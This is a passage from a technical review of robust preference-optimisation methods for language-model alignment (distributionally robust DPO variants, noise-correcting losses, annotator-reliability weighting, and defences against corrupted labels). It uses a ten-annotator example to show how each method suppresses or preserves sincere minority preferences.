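The researchers also tested robust training with people. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, mixed in different proportions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each used one system to retype ten tweets in one dialect, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. From 1,000 responses, the researchers simulated how the user base would change over time. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out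 of 5 and the share who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85, while the majority lost only a little. The workers were stand-ins who did not have to speak the dialect they typed. Their comments suggest they liked having slang completed for them.

Hashimoto and colleagues note that their method may miss the group that fares worst. A group that is well served on average may still contain some badly fitted examples, and the worst-case distribution within the allowed radius may put extra weight on those instead. They also warn that high-loss examples planted by an attacker can easily resemble a minority.

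Radii chosen on statistical grounds tend to be much smaller than these. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, add worst-case sets to REBEL, which trains a language model by regression on the difference between two answers' rewards. They prove a trade-off in the choice of radius. If the radius stays large enough for the set to contain the distribution that produced the data, the estimation error may shrink only in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. A radius that shrinks faster restores the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate, at which halving the error takes four times as much data, but the set may then no longer contain the true distribution.

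For a simulation with $K$ groups, Sahu and Wells set the chi-squared radius to a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, divided by $n$. With five groups, 10,000 labels and 95% coverage, the radius is about 0.00095. Allowing a group's share to rise from 10% to 20% requires a radius of 0.11, more than a hundred times as large. The smaller radius therefore covers random sampling error but hardly any recruitment bias.

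### Total variation

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, no matter where it moves. In theory, a radius of 0.1 therefore allows a population in which a tenth of people hold a view that no annotator expressed, as in the last row of the table. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* uses this distance but defines it through the ratio $Q/\hat P$, and its algorithm only reweights the preference pairs in each batch. In practice, unexpressed views still have zero probability, as they do under KL.

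The weights are more extreme than under KL. To raise the loss as much as possible, the adversary moves weight from the best-fitted pairs to the single worst-fitted one. At a radius of 0.2, the best-fitted fifth of the batch gets no weight, and the worst-fitted pair gets more than a fifth of the total, even if its label is an annotator's mistake.

The paper focuses on prompts, and its theory assumes that labels come from an expert annotator with one true reward function, so it can represent dissent only as randomness. After training the reward model, the method trains the language model against a second adversary, which gives more weight to prompts on which the answers score badly. This adversary can represent people who ask different questions, as long as their judgments of the answers would match the reward model's scores.

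The researchers trained reward models from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Models with standard training averaged 72.3%, and those with robust training at a radius of 0.2 averaged 72.9%, a difference within the standard errors. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on hard chat questions. At a radius of 1.0, where the algorithm trains on only the worst-fitted pair in each batch, the average dropped to 46.4%, which is worse than guessing.

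Their robust DPO did better with large radii. Its score rose from 61.1 to 64.4 at a radius of 0.4 on MT Bench, a set of conversation tasks outside the training data, and from 60.9 to 64.5 at a radius of 1.0 on held-out data from the training distribution. Training for robustness to a shift should normally lower performance when no shift occurs, so some of the improvement probably came from training more on hard pairs. None of these tests changed who was judging.

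### Sets that can invent labels or text

Wasserstein distances allow the adversary to create examples that are not in the data. They measure the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between points:

$$W_p(Q, \hat P) = \min_{\gamma} \int d(z, z')^p \, d\gamma(z, z').$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan for what to move where, and $d$ is the ground metric, which measures how far apart two examples are. The designer has to supply $d$, and it contains most of the assumptions about people. If flipping a label moves an example a distance of 1, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary flip one label in ten, so it can put a dissenter on a unanimous panel. If that distance is infinite, the panel stays unanimous whatever the radius. The set can also include prompts that nobody wrote, such as a recorded question rephrased in another dialect, if $d$ treats the two versions as close.

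Xu and colleagues define a Wasserstein set for their other method, WDPO, over prompts, answers and labels together. They do not specify $d$, and in their proofs the worst case can take either value of the label. In theory, WDPO can therefore represent dissent that nobody expressed.

The version they run is different. Searching over all possible texts and labels is impractical, so they use an approximation that replaces the adversary with a penalty on the gradient of the loss. It holds when the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it suits sampling error better than a lasting difference between populations. Words are discrete and have no gradient, so the software computes it at the embedding layer, where the model turns words into vectors. After a further simplification, the loss for each pair is

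$$\ell(\theta; z) + \rho_o \,\|\nabla_z \ell(\theta; z)\|^2,$$

where $\rho_o$ is a constant that they tune. The penalty asks how much the loss would change if the vectors for the prompt and answers moved slightly. The label does not move at all.

The ten annotators show what is lost. Let $G$ be the squared sensitivity of the reward difference to small changes in the vectors. It is the same for all ten labels, because they concern the same text. The penalty is then $\rho_o G(1-p)^2$ for a label for A and $\rho_o G p^2$ for the label for B, so its average is

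$$\rho_o\, G\,\big[\,0.9\,(1-p)^2 + 0.1\,p^2\,\big].$$

For a fixed $G$, this is smallest at $p = 0.90$, which also minimizes the average loss. With a unanimous panel, the minimum is at 1. The penalty can affect the fit only by making the model less sensitive to wording, which may also shrink its reward differences somewhat. The practical version of WDPO therefore accounts for users who phrase things a little differently and want the same answers, but it adds no users who would choose B.

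### A separate set for every vote

Kim and colleagues take the opposite approach and let the adversary change only the preferences. They argue that developers control the prompts and answers and can collect more of them, whereas people stay subjective and inconsistent however much data there is. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer A for every pair, and puts a chi-squared set around each estimate:

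$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

The worst case for a model that favours A is the lowest $p$ in this range, which is $q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$, or zero if that is negative. With $q = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the square root is about 0.095, so the model fits 0.805 instead of 0.9. The one label in ten that goes against A then counts about 2.2 times as much as each of the others.

On a vote of six to four, the same radius reaches down to 0.445, which would make B the favourite. As soon as the model favoured B, however, the adversary would push the other way, so the fit settles at 0.50. For each radius there is a largest majority that DPO-PRO treats as a tie. The table gives it for the four radii in the experiments, with the fitted probability of A for three votes:

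| Radius $\rho$ | Nine to one | Six to four | Ten to none | Largest majority treated as a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.873 | 0.556 | 1 | 54% |
| 0.03 | 0.848 | 0.515 | 1 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0.805 | 0.50 | 1 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.736 | 0.50 | 1 | 74% |

The column for a unanimous vote matters most for missing people. When $q$ is 1, the product $q(1-q)$ is zero and the set shrinks to a single point. DPO-PRO then treats the ten annotators' vote as certain, although ten random people could all choose A even if as many as 31% of the population preferred B (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Their agreement is even weaker evidence if they were recruited because they resemble one another. DPO-PRO adds no caution when a panel is unanimous because nobody with the other view was on it, since it adds the most caution to split votes.

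DPO-PRO treats a pair with a single label as unanimous, and Kim and colleagues point out that the method is then identical to ordinary DPO. They suggest replacing a label of 1 with $1 - \epsilon$ for users who want more protection. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the model fits a preference probability of about 0.88 on every pair. The dissent here comes from the designer, who assumes it is as likely on a question of arithmetic as on a question of religion.

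### Experiments in which reward models stand in for people

Xu and colleagues tested whether their methods cope with a change in preferences, but no person's preferences entered the tests. In their smallest experiment, a version of GPT-2 scored short texts for emotions. They combined its scores for anger and fear into one reward,

$$r(\alpha) = \alpha\, r_{\text{anger}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{fear}},$$

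and used the Bradley-Terry model to generate labels at $\alpha = 0.1$. They then tested the trained models at values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO did best near the training value and got much worse as the reward moved towards anger, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed fairly level.

This is a real change in what counts as a good answer, and the robust methods handled it better. But an $\alpha$ of 0.1 describes a single judge who cares a little about anger in every comparison, not nine people who like fear and one who likes anger. The training data contained no minority whose labels the adversary could have given more weight, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to one.

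The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 qualities such as honesty and verbosity. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on labels based on two qualities at a time, then scored it on five measures, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures in each of three trials. The measures included helpfulness, correctness, coherence and honesty. A good answer can usually score well on all of these at once, so a population that wants the opposite of what the annotators wanted would be a harder test.

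In the largest experiment, ArmoRM scored ten answers to each prompt, and the highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected answers. Every label therefore agreed with the reward model, so there was no dissent at all. The researchers evaluated the results on a public leaderboard of general abilities:

| Model and method | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
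| Llama 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B, KLDPO ($\tau = 0.005$) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama 8B, KLDPO ($\tau = 0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO's gains in following instructions and mathematics are large. However, the 8B model scored lower in mathematics after DPO than the 1B model did (0.03 against 0.08), which suggests that DPO damaged the 8B model and that KLDPO did less harm. Doing less harm is useful, but it has little to do with whether the model serves people who are underrepresented in the data.

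Kim and colleagues also used a reward model as the public. They took prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, and treated the probabilities from a reward model called Eurus 7B as the true preferences $q^*$. To simulate noise, they trained on $q_\alpha = (1-\alpha)q^* + \alpha(1-q^*)$, where $\alpha$ is now the chance of a flip. They then counted how often the trained model's answer scored higher than the dataset's preferred answer:

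| Chance of a flip, $\alpha$ | DPO (%) | Dr. DPO (%) | DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ (%) | DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.03$ (%) | DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.80 | 29.40 | 32.56 | 31.31 | 27.20 |
| 0.3 | 28.23 | 29.14 | 27.76 | 27.70 | 27.04 |
| 0.6 | 21.77 | 21.36 | 22.02 | 23.21 | 24.06 |

They wrote that DPO-PRO performed best at every noise level on this kind of measure, but at $\alpha = 0.3$ all three versions of it did worse than both competing methods. The same team's fuller paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges the weaker results at that level.

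At $\alpha = 0.6$, more labels are flipped than correct, and every training probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and leans towards the wrong answer. At $\rho = 0.1$, DPO-PRO treats any majority up to 65% as a tie, so it should learn almost nothing from such data, while DPO learns the reverse of the true preferences. This explains DPO-PRO's advantage. Learning almost nothing is the best response to these flipped labels, but if the 60% were a real majority, DPO-PRO would disregard their preference.

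The fuller paper also tests DPO-PRO in a simulation of a phone service that the non-profit ARMMAN runs for mothers. Its health workers can call only some of the mothers each week. The simulation had 2,100 mothers and 210 calls. A language model turned an instruction such as "prioritize older individuals" into a scoring rule, and a planner used the rule to allocate the calls. The preference data compared pairs of scoring rules.

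Here $q$ came from ten votes on each pair, all from the same AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, answering the same question. The votes measure how consistently that judge answers, and a unanimous vote means only that it gave the same answer ten times. No health worker or mother voted, so the votes could not record their dissent.

DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.3$ scored 5,797 without added noise, compared with 5,465 for DPO, as measured by reward functions that people had written for the task. When the researchers flipped 30% of the preferences, the scores rose to 5,905 and 5,707. Every fine-tuned model did better with added noise. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes were already unreliable and that more noise kept the models from fitting quirks in those votes. If they are right, the experiment provides little evidence about how well the method handles disagreement between people.

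Asked to favour midday calls, the DPO model rewarded both the 10:30 to 12:30 and 12:30 to 3:00 slots, whereas DPO-PRO rewarded only the later one. Kim and colleagues attribute the broader reading to chance patterns in noisy data and consider the narrower one suitably cautious. They may be right, but if some health workers count late morning as midday, DPO-PRO has left out a slot they meant to include.

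## What do noise-correcting losses assume about human error?

The methods described so far allow for a range of possible populations without assuming why the tenth annotator chose B. Noise-correcting losses assume that each label has a true version and that some labels were reversed by accident. Simple algebra can correct for such errors, but it also removes a real preference if the tenth annotator sincerely prefers B.

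### A fixed chance of reversal

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every true label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$, whoever the annotator is and whatever the comparison. The rate must be below one half. If a share $q$ of the true labels favour A, the share in the data is

$$\tilde q = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{\tilde q - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

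Flips move the share towards one half, and the second formula reverses this. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a vote of nine to one for A gives $q = 0.8/0.8 = 1$. Under this model, all ten annotators preferred A and one label was flipped.

Their loss, rDPO, builds this correction into training. Write $\ell(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on a label as recorded and $\ell(l,w)$ for the loss on the same label reversed. The corrected loss is

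$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The subtracted term cancels what the flips add, so the corrected loss on noisy labels, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the true labels. The correction increases the amount of data needed by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 25 at 0.4.

Label smoothing is an older remedy for the same supposed noise, and Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed it for DPO in 2023. It changes the sign of the second term and drops the denominator:

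$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w).$$

### Two remedies that pull in opposite directions

On the ten labels, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average corrected loss is exactly $-\log p$, which is what the average uncorrected loss would be if the person who chose B had also chosen A. The average smoothed loss is $-0.82\log p - 0.18\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.82$.

| Loss | Weight of the tenth label | Fitted probability of A, nine to one | Fitted probability of A, six to four |
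|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Average loss | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | about 2 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The 0.82 is the share of labels favouring A that we would expect in the data if 90% of the true labels favoured A and a tenth of all labels were then flipped. Smoothing therefore adds noise to the recorded vote instead of removing it, as correction does. Smoothing can still help by keeping a model from becoming overconfident, but a developer who uses it against annotators' mistakes trains the model as if people like the tenth annotator were nearly twice as common as they are in the data.

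The gradients show how correction raises the probability of A. When the model gives A a probability of 0.90, each of the nine labels for A pulls with a strength of 0.1 under ordinary DPO, and the one label for B pulls with 0.9. Correction adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.125$ to the pull of every label. The label for B now pulls harder, at 1.025, but the nine labels for A have a combined pull of 2.025, so the probability of A rises. Dr. DPO reaches a similar fit by weakening the label for B. Smoothing subtracts 0.1 from the pull of every label, which leaves the labels for A with no pull and the label for B with 0.8, so the probability of A falls.

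The extra 0.125 stays the same however well the model fits a label. If all the recorded labels on a pair favour A, the corrected loss has no minimum and keeps widening the gap between the two rewards. Most pairs have only one label, so something else has to stop the gap from growing, such as opposite choices on similar comparisons or an early end to training. The gap also grows without limit if $\varepsilon$ exceeds the share of dissenters, so the loss in effect erases any minority up to size $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, the formula gives an impossible true share of 1.17 for A.

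### What happens when labels flip at random

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows $\varepsilon$, and they tested their loss on a task where the true reward was known. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, completed film reviews from their opening words, and a sentiment classifier gave more positive reviews a higher reward. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed, then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with the corrected loss had an average reward of 0.99, the same as a model trained with DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO gave 0.88 and smoothing 0.83. When the researchers trained a separate reward model instead, correction again did best (0.94), but smoothing (0.87) beat ordinary training (0.78).

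This test satisfies the assumption by design, because one classifier provides every true label. The assumption may not hold for Anthropic's dialogue data. The researchers tried four values of $\varepsilon$ on those data and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With GPT-4 as the judge, correction improved the win rate of Llama 2 7B by 51.2% over its starting point, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for smoothing. This improvement doesn't show whether the labels that lost influence were mistakes.

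Random flips can do little harm even when the loss doesn't correct for them. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies data that form two clusters in the model's internal representation, with opposite correct answers, and measures how often the trained model ranks a new pair wrongly. If the clusters are tight and far apart, this error stays near zero until the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is close to one half, and with more data it stays near zero even closer to one half. This is because the average pull towards the true label is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$, so flips weaken it but don't reverse it while $\varepsilon$ is below one half. For looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Near one half the error rises roughly linearly, and at one half the labels carry no information, so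 the model is wrong half the time.

Im and Li checked this on Llama 3.1 8B with statements that express or reject a trait. As the flip rate rose, accuracy declined sooner for "desire to remove safety precautions" than for a trait whose two kinds of statement lay farther apart in the model's representation.

These results define an error as a departure from the clean label. So if the clean label ranks A first, a model that always does the same makes no errors, even if 45% of people sincerely prefer B.

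### A reliability for each annotator

A single $\varepsilon$ treats careful and careless annotators alike. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each annotator $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that their label matches a "noise-free" preference. It builds on Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for estimating observers' error rates without knowing the right answers.

RE-PO alternates between two steps. It first computes a confidence $c_i$ that label $i$ is correct, using the annotator's reliability and the probability $p_i$ that the model assigns to the label:

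$$c_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

It then trains on the label with weight $c_i$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-c_i$, and resets each annotator's reliability to the average confidence in their labels.

Suppose the same nine annotators choose A and the same tenth chooses B on every comparison. Everyone starts with a reliability of 0.90, the value used in the main experiments, and the model starts from the ordinary fit. If the model refits fully in each round, the numbers develop as follows:

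| Round | Tenth annotator's reliability | Fitted probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | above 0.999 |

Real training changes these values more gradually, but in the same direction. Someone who chose at random would end up with a reliability near 0.5 and almost no influence. The consistent dissenter is worse off, because below 0.5 a vote for B counts as evidence for A. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) describes the same property in an earlier algorithm as an advantage, since malicious raters who are always wrong can then help confirm the right label. This makes sense when a question has one right answer, but a person with a stable minority preference produces the same pattern of votes as a malicious rater.

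Liu and colleagues describe a milder version, in which annotators share one reward but differ in how closely their choices follow it. If that closeness can't fall below zero, the model treats an annotator who disagrees with the shared reward as choosing at random.

Cao and colleagues applied RE-PO to MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. Most annotators ended up with reliabilities near 1, but a persistent minority scored much lower. The researchers call these annotators noisy, although their scores fell because they disagreed with the model's developing preferences. The scores alone can't distinguish careless annotators from those with a different view.

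Training on MultiPref with RE-PO raised the win rate of Llama 3 8B from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge. The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral 7B, came on a dataset without annotator identities, where RE-PO estimated one reliability for all the labels, so it could not have come from distinguishing between annotators. The gain also depended on the starting reliability, since other starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 all gave win rates of about 31%. In the same comparison, the uniform correction reached 28.1%, no better than ordinary DPO.

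*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also estimates "ground-truth" labels and reliability scores. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) instead predicts each annotator's labels, and it matched or beat the baseline models on seven subjective classification tasks. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) presents a later model of this kind, which learned minority votes that a single-truth model discards. Such models can represent the tenth annotator's reliable preference for B, which a single reliability score cannot.

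### Errors that depend on the comparison

People probably make more mistakes when two answers are close. Im and Li therefore consider a second kind of noise, in which the label is correct with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\omega}\right),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and a larger $\omega$ means noisier labels. With $\omega = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry model itself, and the average loss already fits it. Disagreement then measures how close the answers are. That is a good description of two nearly identical summaries. But if half the annotators strongly prefer a blunt answer and half strongly prefer a gentle one, the formula turns the split into a tie between equally good answers.

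*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. This could distinguish a strong dissenter from someone who found the answers almost equal, but the paper's main experiments derived the comparisons from AI evaluators' scores.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary with the length of the answers, how predictable their text is and how far apart their rewards are. They assume a "general human intention model" and attribute noise mostly to outside causes such as distraction or tampering. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a flip rate $\varepsilon_i$ for each pair and minimises

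$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i)\big].$$

When the estimated error rate is 0.5, the label has no effect on training, which would suit the labels that Ghafouri and colleagues say express no preference. Above 0.5, FA-DPO trains the model to prefer the response the annotator rejected.

To test it, the researchers trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback. They removed pairs with similar scores and then flipped labels on particular kinds of pair instead of at random. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels:

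| Share flipped | DPO (%) | Smoothing (%) | Uniform correction (%) | FA-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.22 | 67.20 | 70.13 | 73.05 |
| 20% | 58.63 | 59.00 | 61.70 | 69.77 |
| 40% | 51.87 | 53.93 | 47.67 | 70.77 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the uniform correction does worse than chance, so assuming that errors are random can badly hurt performance when they follow a pattern. FA-DPO performs far better because it learns the pattern. But sincere disagreement also follows patterns, so with real annotators FA-DPO could reverse a group's choices on the comparisons where the group differs from everyone else.

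The newest of these methods still assume a true ordering. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers both random flips and errors on close comparisons, and reweights single tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole answers. It treats the observed dataset as a corrupted version of a noise-free one.

### Minority taste as a defect in the data

Most of these papers don't discuss sincere dissent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) discuss it in *When Preferences Diverge*, but choose to suppress it. They study image generators and divide minority labels into annotators' errors and "valid but niche preferences". In their example of a niche preference, 25 people compared two illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat, and 18 preferred one and seven the other. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, reduces the influence of both types of label.

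The paper weights each pair by $1/(1+k_1u)$, where the score $u$ is the product of how far the model's predictions contradict the label and how much those predictions vary. It calls these two quantities "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but the "annotators" are versions of the model from different stages of training. With $k_1 = 10$, a setting used in the experiments, a score of 0.1 halves the pair's weight. The score doesn't distinguish a person's mistake from unusual taste.

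Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of 959,000 preferences. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, ordinary DPO scored 0.00 on ImageReward, an automatic measure of image quality, and Adaptive-DPO scored 0.34. Without added flips, ordinary DPO scored 0.16, the uniform correction scored 0.20, and Adaptive-DPO scored 0.43. The researchers acknowledge that random flips differ from real minority preferences, and they present the scores without added flips as evidence that Adaptive-DPO handles those preferences too.

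But all their numerical measures are automatic scores, which are a poor test of whether an image would please the seven people who disagreed with the other 18. The same problem affects a comparison in which four scoring models and the original human label voted on each pair. Retraining on the majority's choice raised the ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.32, but ImageReward was one of the four models. A developer who wants images that most people like may not mind losing unusual tastes, but the scores don't estimate what the minority loses.

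### Questions with a checkable answer

Assuming one true label is reasonable when someone can check the answer. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their method with two answers about the capital of Australia, Canberra and Sydney. If nine annotators choose Canberra and one chooses Sydney, the tenth is wrong, and a fitted probability of 1 that Canberra is preferred is better than 0.90.

RE-PO found similar cases in real data. One prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14. Both answers gave the right number, but the one labelled as preferred continued with a long series of invented exercises, several of them wrong. RE-PO estimated a probability of only 0.037 that this label was correct, and few people would argue that it reflected a minority taste.

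Estimating each annotator's reliability can also recover the true labels more accurately than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations in which every item has a true category. With three labels per item and no adversarial annotators, the majority vote was right 85.4% of the time, and the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates reliability, was right 88.7% of the time. When annotators' error rates depended on the true category, the method's advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 percentage points.

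Even when an answer can be checked, noise correction does not help if most annotators make the same mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. If six of ten annotators prefer such an answer, correction with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises its fitted probability from 0.60 to 0.625, further from the truth.

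The same textbook points out that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long. General preference datasets contain both factual questions and questions of taste like this one, and the uniform correction applies one $\varepsilon$ to all of them. A developer who sets $\varepsilon$ from the error rate on factual questions therefore also decides how much disagreement to remove from questions of taste.

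## What do defences against malicious or strategic annotators assume?

Correcting for an average error rate won't undo the damage from annotators who mislabel on purpose, because their false labels aren't random. An attacker wants the system to fail or serve some harmful purpose, and the attacker's labels carry no information about what users would like. A strategic annotator has a real preference about how the system should behave and misreports it to move the system toward it.

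Giving the tenth label no weight removes an attacker's influence, but if the tenth annotator is strategic, it also discards a real preference along with the exaggeration. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Researchers use robust statistics against attackers. For strategic annotators they use mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that make honesty each person's best strategy.

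### A bounded share of arbitrary labels

Defences against attackers usually limit how much of the data the attacker controls and assume nothing about what happens within that limit. In the standard version, Huber contamination, the data come from a mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,H,$$

where $P$ is the clean distribution, $H$ can be anything, and $\varepsilon$ is now the corrupted share. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use the name for a harsher rule. Their attacker inspects the finished dataset and then rewrites up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the preference pairs, including the answers. They want the method to handle "inherent human subjectivity" as well as attacks, so sincere differences of taste also count towards $\varepsilon$.

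Their method first looks for the reward function that best explains the best-fitting part of the data:

$$\max_\theta \; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N} \; \sum_{i \in S} \log P_\theta(\text{label } i).$$

The algorithm uses a min-min strategy. It fits a reward function, discards the worst-fitted share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, refits, and repeats until the fit hardly improves. If nine of ten annotators prefer A and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it drops the tenth annotator's label and fits a probability of 1 for A. On a vote of six to four, it drops one of the four and fits 0.67. In a large dataset, the limit on discarded labels applies to all the pairs together, and the algorithm discards the labels with the lowest predicted probability first. A lone dissenter's label on a lopsided question is therefore more likely to be discarded than the label of one of four dissenters on a divided question.

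The method then trains a policy cautiously, allowing for the remaining uncertainty about the reward. Mandal and colleagues bound how far this policy falls short of the best one for the true reward. The bound depends on how varied the recorded comparisons are. If they vary in every direction that could affect the reward, the bound grows almost in proportion to the corrupted share $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. If they cover only what is relevant to the benchmark policy, the bound grows like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ lowers it by only 16%. With a further condition on coverage, it grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and halving $\varepsilon$ lowers it by 29%.

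More data from the same sources does not remove these terms, because $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share of the data. The theory also assumes that a single reward function, linear in known features, produced all the uncorrupted labels. If the 10% of labels treated as corrupted come from a sincere minority, the guarantee still holds, but the policy is guaranteed to be nearly optimal only for the other 90%.

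### Corrupted labels as rare outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that corruption is rare. Their method, R3M, gives each label its own correction $\delta_i$ in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{label } i) = \sigma(m_i + \delta_i).$$

Here $m_i$ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. A positive $\delta_i$ accounts for a surprising label without any change in the rewards. Free corrections could account for every label, so the training loss includes a charge of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ for each. The best correction is then

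$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - m_i,\; 0\right\}.$$

R3M therefore flags every label to which the model gives a probability below $1-\lambda$. Substituting the correction back into the loss shows that a flag caps the label's pull on the rewards at $\lambda$, however badly the label fits. The cap gives the following results for the ten annotators:

| Objective | Weight of the tenth label | Fitted probability of A, nine to one | Fitted probability of A, six to four |
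|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| R3M, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.53 | 0.944 | 0.67 |
| R3M, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.989 | 0.93 |
| Trimmed likelihood, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated rewards is at most a constant times

$$\frac{4s + C_0 M}{n},$$

where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels, $n$ is the number of all labels, $M$ is the number of possible prompt-answer combinations and $C_0$ is a constant. The bound shrinks to zero only if $s$ grows more slowly than $n$. If $s$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$, for example, 10,000 labels include 100 corrupted ones and a million include 1,000, so the corrupted share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

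If a minority supplies a tenth of the labels, the term $4s/n$ stays at 0.4 however much data the developers collect, so a stable minority does not meet the condition. The flagging rule has no such condition because it depends only on the probability the model assigns to a label. At both settings in the table, R3M flags the tenth annotator's label and none of the other nine.

The theorem also doesn't quite cover the method. Its penalty is so high (equivalent to $\lambda = 1$ in the rule above) that every correction $\delta_i$ is zero, so the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood and flags nothing.

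In experiments with Llama 2 7B, R3M flagged 1.2% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and 10.8% in a dataset of summaries. With Claude 3 as the judge, the R3M version of DPO beat the starting model 64.1% of the time on dialogue, compared with 59.9% for ordinary DPO, and 62.1% of the time on summaries, compared with 57.7%. Claude 3 also agreed less often with the flagged labels than with the rest, which Bukharin and colleagues take as evidence that R3M finds outliers. Labelling mistakes would produce that pattern, but so would minority tastes if the AI judge favours majority tastes.

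R3M was tested on simulated robot tasks with a known reward, with the labels reversed on the clearest comparisons. At the highest level of corruption, one simulated robot reached only 21% of the attainable performance with R3M and 9% with ordinary training.

### A fixed number of flipped labels

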